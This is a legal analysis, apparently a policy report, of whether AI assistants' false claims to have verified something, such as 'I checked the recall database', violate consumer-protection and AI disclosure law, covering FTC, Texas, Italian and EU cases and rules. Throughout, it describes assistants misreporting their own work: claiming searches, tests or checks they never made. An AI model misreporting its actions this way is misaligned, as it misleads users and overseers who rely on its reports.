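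In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the small print didn't protect the companies, because a mailing can create a misleading net impression even if it contains truthful disclosures. Most recipients evidently thought they were settling a small debt. The trial court had ordered more than $17 million in consumer redress.

The companies also argued that the FTC had to prove consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the harm. Tushnet notes that the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because that requirement belongs to the separate test for unfair practices. An AI company therefore can't defeat a deception claim just by showing that the parent could have searched the public database.

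*FTC v. Direct Marketing Concepts* (2010) concerned infomercials claiming that two dietary supplements, Coral Calcium and Supreme Greens, could cure or prevent diseases such as cancer and Parkinson's. According to the FTC, the sellers had no scientific proof for these claims. The First Circuit upheld the $48 million judgment against them and gave no weight to their disclaimers. Under its standard, a disclaimer must be prominent and clear enough to change the apparent meaning of the claim and leave an accurate impression. Otherwise, it may only give the audience two contradictory messages.

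Courts sometimes apply this rule without a trial, which not every judge accepts. In *FTC v. AMG Capital Management, LLC* (2018), a payday lender's loan document prominently suggested that a $300 loan would cost $390 to repay. Less prominent terms below allowed automatic renewals that could raise the total to $975. The Ninth Circuit found the document deceptive as a matter of law. Judge Bea agreed only because *Cyberspace.com* and later precedents required it. An AI company would probably want a trial on how users understand its notice.

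Disclosures can work, however. The FTC excused a contest advertisement with a possibly misleading headline because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. It also accepts fine print for minor qualifications. In 1976, the Third Circuit overturned the FTC's finding that no added wording could fix the slogan "Instant Tax Refund".

The notice on an AI assistant's screen is in some ways better than the print on the back of a cheque. It is short, often appears next to the box where users type, and stays there throughout the conversation. If it fails, that is more likely because of its content than its position.

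Two older cases in the 1983 statement are closer to this problem. Listerine's maker stated in its advertising that the mouthwash couldn't absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC held that the first statement didn't correct the false message of the second. Contracts at Peacock Buick, a car dealer, disclosed that buyers didn't need to take out credit life insurance, but the FTC found that salespeople had sometimes persuaded buyers to ignore the disclosure. An assistant's "I checked" could similarly lead a parent to ignore a notice to verify important information, because the parent may think the assistant has just done so.

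### Why warnings helped OpenAI in Walters

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), warnings helped OpenAI win. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was using ChatGPT to research a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT accurately summarised parts of the complaint that he pasted in. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, it first replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. He tried again, and it produced a summary saying the organisation had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. The real complaint didn't mention Walters.

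Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because she found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, and OpenAI's terms and on-screen notices warned of inaccurate output. Riehl also had other information about the lawsuit, and within about an hour and a half he established that the summary was false.

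The summary was also an implied verification claim, since nobody can honestly summarise a document without reading it. But the case is weaker support for an AI company that relies on warnings than it looks, because the judge was deciding whether the output had damaged Walters's reputation. That depended heavily on how Riehl, the only person who read it, had understood it, and Riehl didn't believe it. Under Section 5, the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone believed the claim, only that it was likely to mislead a significant minority of reasonable users. Many of those users, unlike Riehl, won't be journalists with other sources to hand.

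Walters also lost because he couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage the law would compensate. The FTC can establish deception without proving negligence or actual loss.

The warnings in *Walters* were also unusually specific. "I cannot open this link" directly contradicts an apparent summary of the linked document, while "AI can make mistakes" does not. If an assistant had told the parent that it had no access to the recall database and had then written "I checked the recall database", the company could usefully cite *Walters*. It would still have to explain why a reasonable parent should believe the first statement and not the second, especially now that many assistants can search.

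### What the terms of service promise

Companies also disclaim accuracy in their terms. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the November 2025 terms for European consumers of six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people independently coded each set of terms, and a team member with experience of legal terms settled disagreements. All six companies disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance of accuracy or performance. They also made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the company's rules. Paying customers got the same terms as everyone else.

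These terms may limit what a customer can recover for breach of contract, but they are weak evidence of what users understood. Pandit and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most people don't read such documents. The FTC's draft accuracy statement also treats a disclosure in the terms of service as inadequate.

Even reading the terms would not correct a parent's belief that the assistant looks up recalls before answering, because none of the six sets clearly described the service's features. Pandit and colleagues also argue that the terms may be unfair under EU law, because they make users responsible for outputs that users have little means to control.

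### Whether warnings change what people do

Research gives general warnings only modest support. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school admissions test or estimate quantities in pictures. Participants answered once on their own, then saw an AI system's advice and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice, while others saw uncertain parts highlighted or received advice that didn't state the answer outright. These measures reduced over-reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI's advice.

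A disclaimer has some value because it can make people more cautious, but a parent doesn't need to be equally suspicious of every answer. A useful warning would show which answers followed a search, and a notice that is the same for every answer can't do that.

O'Brien and colleagues cite another study, in which beginning programmers assumed that AI-written code was correct even after the researchers told them it might contain bugs. In the medical experiment, the first-person doubts were part of the answers, and they changed what people did. The two studies had different tasks and participants, so we can't tell how much the position of the warning contributed to the different results.

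None of these experiments tested a general warning beside a specific claim to have checked, the combination a court would have to judge. Participants also saw the warnings for perhaps half an hour. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year may have stopped noticing the warning, or may have learned from experience to take it seriously.

### A warning of error beside a claim of checking

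The main weakness of the warning "AI can make mistakes" is that it doesn't contradict "I checked". Suppose a surveyor's report includes both a warning that surveys can miss defects and the statement "I inspected the roof". A buyer will understand that the surveyor may have overlooked a cracked tile, but not that the surveyor may never have looked at the roof. Similarly, the parent can accept that an assistant might misread a recall notice and still believe that it searched for one.

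Under the First Circuit's standard, the general notice does not change the apparent meaning of Answer A. To change it, a notice would have to be about checking, such as "This assistant sometimes reports searches that it did not make." A company might be reluctant to display that, because it would tell users to disregard every such report, including the true ones.

The company's best reply is that users don't read warnings so literally. Someone who knows that chatbots invent court cases may suspect that they invent searches too, and so give little weight to "I checked". If nearly all users did this, the statement would mislead few people and have little effect on what they do.

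A simple calculation shows how far that reply goes. Let *q* be the probability that the parent gives to "I checked" being true, *a* the accuracy they expect from an answer with a lookup, and *b* the accuracy they expect from one without. Their confidence in the answer should then be

confidence = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose the parent expects 99% accuracy with a lookup and 90% without, and thinks "I checked" is true seven times in ten. Their confidence in the answer is then about 96%, compared with 90% if they knew there had been no lookup. Discounting the claim reduces its effect by three-tenths. In this model, the effect disappears only if the parent gives the claim no credit or sees no value in a lookup.

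Some users may come close to that. Lawyers have read many news stories about invented cases, and a programmer may have caught an assistant reporting tests that it never ran. The FTC judges a claim by its intended audience, so a company selling to such people would have a better argument than one selling to parents. The company would still need evidence of what its users believe, since people who know that an assistant gets facts wrong may not know that it misreports its own actions.

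The reply is also more useful for Answers C and D, where a reader has to infer a check from a link or a bare answer. A general reminder that AI is fallible might make a few readers less willing to infer one. A specific notice, such as "Answered from memory, with no search" beside Answer D, would work much better, because a reasonable parent who read it would not believe the assistant had looked anything up. The same notice beside Answer A would only contradict the words "I checked", so the company would do better to remove them.

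## Enforcement against AI companies

No enforcer appears to have charged a company because its AI assistant falsely told a user that it had checked something. Most consumer protection cases against AI companies concern their advertising, and others concern missing warnings or dangerous answers. In the few closest cases, the company advertised a check that its product didn't make or a test result that it allegedly couldn't support.

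### DoNotPay's untested robot lawyer

In September 2024, the FTC (2024) announced Operation AI Comply, five actions against businesses that used "AI hype" or sold AI tools that could deceive people. Three were against companies that sold supposedly AI-powered online shops and promised buyers an income. The other two, against DoNotPay and Rytr, are more relevant to AI assistants.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer", at one point for $36 every two months. The chatbot offered to write demand letters, contracts and court forms. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Complaint* alleges that the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It also alleges that DoNotPay's employees hadn't tested the quality and accuracy of most of the legal documents and advice, and that the company hadn't hired lawyers to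 do so.

The complaint describes a user who wanted to sue over an assault and typed a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot asked for any further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about profile settings whatever the user wrote. It then generated a half-page letter demanding money. The FTC used this output as evidence that the advertising was false, but didn't allege that the replies or letters were themselves deceptive.

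The charge closest to a false verification claim concerned a DoNotPay tool for small businesses. The company advertised that the tool would check a business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the owner's email address. The FTC alleged that the tool did no such analysis. If the tool had told an owner "I checked your website and found no violations", that would have been a false verification claim in an output. But the FTC charged DoNotPay over its advertising, not over anything the tool had reported to an owner.

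DoNotPay's website also misattributed praise for its robot lawyer to the Los Angeles Times. A high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's website that publishes young people's work. The FTC mentioned this in its complaint but didn't make it a separate charge.

DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc., Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. For 20 years, DoNotPay must have competent and reliable evidence before it claims that its service works like a human lawyer or other professional. It also may not misrepresent the service's ability to check a website or document for legal violations.

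Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to add requirements to its DoNotPay order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted disclaimers about possible inaccuracies, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits, including of the underlying AI system's developer. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, replying that the order already required evidence for claims about what the service could do. DoNotPay can therefore comply without putting any warning on its chatbot's answers.

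### Advertised accuracy

Three more FTC settlements involved products that carry out some kind of check every time someone uses them.

| Company and product | What it advertised | What the FTC alleged | Main terms of the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv, weapons scanners | They detect weapons and ignore harmless items | They missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife, and flagged harmless items | Evolv may not misrepresent what its scanners detect, and some schools could cancel their contracts |
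| IntelliVision, facial recognition | It is among the most accurate on the market and has no gender or racial bias | The company had no evidence for either claim | The company must have competent and reliable testing before making such claims |
| Workado, AI-text detector | It is over 98% accurate across all types of text | The company lacked adequate evidence, and the detector was about 53% accurate on non-academic AI-written text | The company must have competent and reliable evidence before making such claims, and must keep it |

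In all three cases, the FTC challenged the advertising, not any individual result. The clearest example is Evolv, whose settlement the FTC announced in November 2024. When a scanner gives no alert, a school guard who trusts it has less reason to search the bag, much as if the scanner had displayed "It is clear". But the FTC didn't have to decide what the lack of an alert conveyed, because Evolv had made express claims about its scanners to the schools that bought them.

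According to the FTC, IntelliVision also made a false claim about how it trained its software. The company said it had used millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. A buyer couldn't have discovered this by using the software. The FTC alleged that the statement was misleading in itself. It approved the final order unanimously.

Workado's detector, by contrast, did analyse the text that users submitted, but it was much less accurate than the company claimed. Its accuracy of 53% was barely better than tossing a coin. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while its customers mostly submitted marketing content. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its website within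 a day of making a claim about accuracy. The FTC later voted 3–0 to approve a final order.

The FTC's case against Air AI, filed in August 2025, is less relevant. Air AI sold software that could supposedly make sales calls in place of human staff. The FTC alleged that the company had made false promises about earnings and refunds, and that some buyers had lost as much as $250,000. The FTC could still seek money through the courts because it also accused Air AI of breaking FTC rules on telemarketing and business opportunities, but no such rule covers an AI assistant's ordinary answers.

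### The hallucination rate that Pieces advertised

The case closest to a false claim about checking accuracy came from Texas. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), four major Texas hospitals gave Pieces patient data to obtain these summaries. The state alleged that the company's accuracy claims were false, misleading or deceptive under Texas consumer protection law.

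A number like that implies that somebody compared the system's output with the truth and counted the errors. It also implies a lot of comparisons. Suppose a company checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and finds no severe hallucinations. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, it needs

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which for small *p* means *n* ≥ 3/*p*, approximately

To show a rate of one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 outputs without a single severe hallucination. The number of summaries this requires depends on what counts as an output. If each summary contains 20 statements and the company counts statements, 15,000 summaries might be enough, provided errors in the same summary are independent. A doctor who assumes the rate is per summary would then think the system far more reliable than the test had shown.

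For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to back up any measure of its system's accuracy that it advertises. The company must either explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces also may not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing methods or its monitoring procedures, and it must disclose known limitations that could harm patients.

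*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2024) presents the settlement as a response to "false and misleading" statements. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement doesn't establish who was right, so it is better evidence of what Texas will investigate than of how often the system hallucinated.

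Pieces' claim about its hallucination rate appeared in marketing and described the system's average performance. An output would contain a false verification claim if, for example, one patient's summary included the line "checked against the medication list" when the system had never opened the list. That line could be false even if Pieces had calculated its overall hallucination rate correctly.

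### Rytr and the means of deception

Rytr's is the only one of these FTC cases in which the agency objected to what an AI tool could write. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could generate product reviews. According to Inside Global Tech's *FTC Announces New Enforcement Actions on Marketing of AI-Enabled Products* (2024), the FTC alleged that the tool gave subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to produce false reviews. The agency also alleged that offering a service that could generate large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair.

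A fake review is similar to a false claim of checking because it tells shoppers that somebody tried the product, but it misleads those shoppers rather than the subscriber who asked for it. The FTC also didn't allege that any subscriber had published a false review. Its evidence was that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews.

The FTC's final order of December 2024 banned Rytr from offering a service for writing reviews. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, two of the five commissioners, dissented. A year later, Ferguson was the FTC's chair, and the White House had told the agency in its AI Action Plan to look for orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC announced on 22 December 2025 that it had set the order aside (Wiggin and Dana, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*).

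In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency concluded that its own complaint hadn't described a violation of Section 5. It listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

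The FTC didn't allege that Rytr itself had written deceptive marketing or that it knew of any false reviews its subscribers had published. The tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Ferguson argued in his dissent that the original theory would equally condemn people who make pencils or word processors.

This reasoning could help a developer whose model runs in another company's product, such as the parenting app. A general-purpose model has many honest uses, so it isn't inherently deceptive. The developer may know from its own tests that the model sometimes reports checks it didn't make, and still not know that a particular app will mislead parents. The FTC would have a better case if the app's company had sent the developer logs of false reports and the developer had done nothing.

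The comparison with Rytr is weaker in one respect. A Rytr subscriber asks for a review, reads it and decides whether to post it, so the subscriber is the obvious person to blame if it is false. The app's company didn't ask for a false "I checked", and nobody there reads the sentence before the parent does, so a developer can't as easily say that its customer chose to deceive someone.

The decision gives less help to a company that offers its own assistant to the public, because the FTC can charge the company directly if the assistant misleads users, without the theory it abandoned in Rytr. In the same order, the agency wrote that it would still act against companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", and cited DoNotPay as an example.

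### Italy's cases on hallucination warnings

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, focused on the assistant's answers instead of its advertising. In April 2025, it opened proceedings against two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The AGCM (2025) alleged that they hadn't given users enough information about the risk of hallucinations. DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, and that it already displayed the notice "Generated by AI, for reference only" below the box where users type. But the notice was in English, even when the user wrote in Italian.

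The AGCM closed the case in December 2025 without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek promised to improve its warnings within 90 days. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* translates part of the new permanent banner as "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies". A similar notice would appear on the registration page and in answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms into Italian and to reduce several kinds of hallucination, including "search hallucinations".

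The AGCM considered the new banner clearer than the old one, partly because it includes the word "always" and mentions inaccuracies. But it is still a general warning, so it doesn't contradict an assistant's claim to have checked.

The decision also describes an assistant answering without a search while its search function is on. In a dispute over jurisdiction, Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, argued that DeepSeek was effectively a search engine and fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. The AGCM disagreed, noting that users have to switch on DeepSeek's "search" function and that even then, the chatbot searches the web only if the question requires it. Otherwise, it answers from what it learned in training.

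Officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into DeepSeek and Google to illustrate the difference between a chatbot and a search engine. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were.

The AGCM didn't allege that the search button misled anyone. People don't expect a web search in response to a greeting, but a question about a recall seems to require one. If the parent had switched on the search function and DeepSeek had answered "It is clear" from its training, the button would be good evidence that the answer implied a search.

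On 30 April 2026, AGCM announced that it had also closed cases against Mistral, a French developer, and the company behind the NOVA AI app (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*, 2026). Both companies agreed to improve their warnings, and the authority again made no finding of infringement.

NOVA AI, which gives users access to several chatbots through one app, also agreed to make clear that it doesn't aggregate or process the chatbots' responses. Without that clarification, a user could have wrongly thought that the app checked the chatbots' answers against each other before showing one. But the clarification describes the service in general, and the AGCM's announcement doesn't mention any answer that claimed such a comparison.

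### Other countries

The strongest example of enforcement over a false statement in an AI output is the German case against Aesthetify. However, a consumer association brought the case, not a government agency, and the chatbot's false claim was about qualifications rather than checking.

Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over its Copilot assistant, but the dispute is about price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft hadn't told subscribers they could keep a cheaper plan without the assistant. In November 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened its first eight investigations under its new consumer powers. They concerned online pricing and sales tactics, not AI answers.

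### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

The main state lawsuits over ChatGPT concern its safety. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

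As in the DoNotPay case, the alleged deception is largely in how the company described its product, and the chatbot's answers are evidence that the description was false. A false claim of checking could be used the same way. If a chatbot told a patient that it had checked two drugs for interactions when it hadn't, a state could cite the conversation to dispute the company's general safety claims. None of the allegations Tech Policy Press describes involves a false claim of checking.

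An earlier investigation in Texas came closer to addressing false claims of checking. In August 2025, the state's attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed mental health professionals and invented qualifications. A false claim to hold a licence, like a false "I checked", gives the user an extra reason to trust the advice. But the licence claim is about who is speaking, so a state can disprove it without knowing what the chatbot did before it answered.

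The FTC is also investigating the largest developers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations and asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not accuse a company of breaking the law.

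The FTC can demand a company's activity logs and its internal tests for false reports, which ordinary users usually can't get. This power could matter for verification claims, although the reported requests were about other subjects.

Enforcers have probably concentrated on marketing partly because this evidence is hard to get. The FTC built its case against DoNotPay partly on screenshots of public web pages, app stores and TikTok posts. A false "I checked" appears in a private conversation, and the user often has no reason to complain because the answer may be right. The FTC's current policy is another likely reason, since its draft accuracy statement says that hallucinations don't by themselves raise issues under Section 5. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that false verification claims are lawful.

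### Which existing orders could cover "I checked"

The DoNotPay order could cover some false claims of checking, because it applies to statements made in connection with advertising, offering or selling DoNotPay's services. For example, its chatbot might tell a visitor, "I checked your website and found 12 legal violations", then offer to fix them for a fee. If the chatbot had not checked the website, the statement would violate the order, because the chatbot would be using a false result to sell a service.

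It is less clear whether the order would apply if DoNotPay's service falsely told an existing subscriber, "I checked your lease, and it complies with the law." DoNotPay could argue that the sale was already over. The FTC could reply that the company sells the subscription again at every renewal, and that reports of completed work encourage customers to renew.

Another difficulty is that the order bars DoNotPay from misrepresenting its service's *ability* to analyse a document, and a service can have that ability without using it. The FTC would do better to rely on a broader provision, which requires evidence for any claim about the service's performance. "I checked your lease" is arguably such a claim, and DoNotPay would have trouble supporting it without a record of the check.

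If the order does cover such answers, its record-keeping rules would also be useful. DoNotPay must keep the materials it relied on for each covered claim until five years after it last made the claim. For "I checked your lease", those materials would presumably include the activity log. The FTC's staff may also pose as customers, so they could ask the chatbot to check a document and then demand the log. When the agency announced the IntelliVision settlement, the maximum civil penalty for violating a final order was $51,744 per violation.

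The Pieces settlement may go further and cover what the product outputs. As WilmerHale describes it, the settlement bars Pieces from misleading "consumers or users" about its products' accuracy, functionality or other features, and this term isn't limited to advertising. If a patient summary falsely said that the system had checked it against the medical record, Texas could argue that Pieces had misled hospital staff about what the product did. But the agreement lasts only five years, and Pieces says the attorney general can end it earlier on request.

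The other settlements would be less useful. The IntelliVision and Workado orders cover claims about particular kinds of product, such as facial recognition and AI detection. DeepSeek promised in Italy to display warnings, and it could keep that promise even if its chatbot falsely wrote "I checked", although the AGCM could open a new case about the false statement.

None of these settlements binds other companies. The FTC can sometimes seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does what the agency has already found deceptive in a case against someone else, but only if the order in that case was contested. DoNotPay settled, so OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would not face a civil penalty under its order for their own assistants' false claims of checking.

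## What existing AI disclosure rules require

The AI disclosure rules that legislators have written since 2024 require companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, mark machine-made content, or document what a model can do. None of the main rules requires a company to disclose whether its assistant carried out a check.

The table shows how each rule applies to the four answers about the car seat, from Answer A ("I checked the recall database today and it is clear") to Answer D ("It is clear").

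| Rule | What it makes a company disclose | Applies from | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The user is dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | A to D need the same notice, whether or not the assistant checked |
| Utah's AI law | The same, usually only if a customer asks | May 2024, narrowed in May 2025 | A to D, if the parent asks |
| Maine's chatbot law | The same, if customers might think that the chatbot is human | September 2025 | A to D, if the parent might think so |
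| California's SB 243 | The same, for companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | Not a shop's bot, but possibly a general assistant |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | A machine made or altered the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | A to D may be too short, but longer answers need a mark |
| California's SB 942 | A machine made or altered an image, video or audio | 2 August 2026 | None in writing, but possibly all four if spoken aloud |
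| California's AB 489 | Nothing, but it bans implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice | 1 January 2026 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A model's capabilities and limitations, to regulators and business customers | 2 August 2025 | None directly |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 13 | Logs and instructions for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | None, because answering recall questions isn't a high-risk use |

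### Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, a provider must design its chatbot so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". A provider is roughly the company that offers a system under its own name. The company behind the parenting app would probably count as one, even though another firm built the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

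The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI, but it only has to tell them that the system is artificial. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. Riskier subjects, such as health or financial advice, probably call for reminders, but a parent could read repeated reminders and still believe an assistant that says "I checked".

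The guidelines are stricter about where the notice appears. A company can't rely on its terms and conditions, or on calling the product an "assistant". Stating only that the system uses large language models isn't enough either, because that doesn't explain what this means for the user.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI agent should identify itself as AI to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it reports its results or relies on another AI system's output. If the parent's assistant hands the recall search to a second model, it should identify itself again, but the guidelines don't clearly require it to tell the parent that another model did the search, or to confirm that the search took place.

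No notice is required if it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI. The guidelines give the example of a coding chatbot available only to professional developers. Much of the research on false claims of checking concerns coding agents, so some of the best-studied products may not need a notice.

A company that displays the notice required by Article 50(1) could still break EU consumer law if its assistant falsely says "I checked". According to the guidelines, Article 50(1) applies alongside that law, including its ban on misleading statements about a service's main characteristics.

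US state laws are narrower. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to tell a customer that they are dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk conversations, such as those involving both health data and medical advice. The state can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation.

Another part of the Utah law is more useful against a false claim of checking. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement. The state would still have to show that the statement was deceptive.

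Maine prohibits a business from using a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly discloses that it isn't. Breaking this rule violates the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. A chatbot that says "I checked the database for you" could help create the impression that it is human, because shoppers are used to hearing this from staff. The disclosure would correct the belief that a person had checked, but shoppers could still believe that a check had taken place.

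California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is AI. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

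### Marking content that a machine made

Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that AI-generated text, images, audio and video are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Software can detect the mark, which readers usually can't see. The penalties are the same as for a missing chatbot notice.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers four extra months to comply for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. That period ended on 2 December, so the duty now covers old and new systems. The Omnibus didn't postpone the chatbot notice.

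Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which six independent experts drafted. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have found it adequate for demonstrating compliance. But signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies.

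The code covers text as well as pictures and sound. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* lists digitally signed metadata (information attached to a file) among the marking methods. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes an optional measure that encourages companies to add richer information to the metadata "to provide additional context". A company might be able to record a database search there, but Article 50 doesn't require it. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers needn't keep a full history of where content came from and how it changed.

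The guidelines also exempt most of the material that could show whether an assistant checked something. An agent's web requests don't need marks, and neither do its intermediate reasoning or its messages to other agents, provided people don't see them. These exemptions make sense because the rule is meant to help people recognise machine-made content, and a reader couldn't mistake a web request for human writing.

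Some visible claims of checking are exempt too. Labels in an app's interface don't need a mark, so "Checking recall records" could appear without one. Comments in code are also exempt, including false ones such as "tested on 14 cases". So are very short outputs, such as single words and image captions. Answer D has three words and Answer A has ten, so either might qualify if it were the whole output.

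Under Article 50(4), a company that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A superficial grammar check by a human isn't enough, even if another AI system has reviewed the text. But this human review happens after the AI has written the text, and the rule covers published text, not an assistant's private answer to a parent.

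### California's rules for images, video and audio

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to become operative in January 2026, but a later law, AB 853, postponed it to August. It covers generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act Becomes Operative* points out that although a text system can meet the Act's definition, the Act's duties apply only to images, video and audio.

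According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), these companies must provide two kinds of disclosure. A latent disclosure is hidden in the file and includes the company's name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. A manifest disclosure is one people can see or hear, and the company only has to offer users the option of including it. The company must also provide a free tool for detecting its own content.

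If a voice assistant spoke Answer A aloud, the Act might require a latent disclosure in the audio. The disclosure would show which system produced the sentence and when, but not whether the system had queried the recall database.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. From January 2027, AB 853 will bar platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering any that don't add the required disclosures, according to CalMatters. TechInformed reported that lawmakers were already considering changes to several of the Act's requirements when it became operative.

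### Why a mark cannot show that the assistant checked

These marking rules concern whether a machine made or altered a piece of content (content provenance), whereas a verification claim concerns what the machine did before it wrote the answer (process provenance).

Text watermarking shows the difference. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, before the model generates each token (a word or piece of a word), software uses the preceding text to choose a set of favoured tokens and makes them more likely. A detector that can reconstruct the sets then counts how many favoured tokens appear. If each set contains half the vocabulary, about half the tokens in ordinary text should be favoured, and noticeably more in watermarked text.

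The method needs a fairly long answer. If half of all tokens are favoured, the chance that an unmarked text of *n* tokens contains only favoured ones is

(1/2)^*n*

If each word counts as one token, that is about 1 in 1,000 for Answer A and 1 in 8 for Answer D. A detector relying on such short texts would wrongly flag a lot of human writing.

For a long answer, the detector might show almost conclusively that the company's model wrote "I checked". But it only counts tokens, so it would give much the same result whether or not the model had queried the database. Similarly, a valid signature in an answer's metadata can show which company's system issued the answer and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the answer is true.

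If a company denied that its assistant had written the statement, a watermark or signature could still help prove that it had, although the company's own chat records would usually be better evidence.

A badly worded label could create a false claim of verification. If an app displayed "Verified" because it had found a valid signature, a parent might think someone had checked the recall information.

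### Implying that a professional gave the advice

California's AB 489 applies existing restrictions on medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. An AI system's advertising and functions may not use words that imply a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce the law, and each prohibited use is a separate violation.

AB 489 could cover a few claims of checking. If a health assistant writes "A pharmacist has reviewed these two drugs" and no pharmacist has, it implies that the advice comes from a licensed person. A false claim that "I checked these two drugs for interactions" probably wouldn't violate the law, because software can do that without a licence. A patient or regulator would need to rely on ordinary deception law to challenge it.

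### Documents for regulators and business customers

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators. Developers must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

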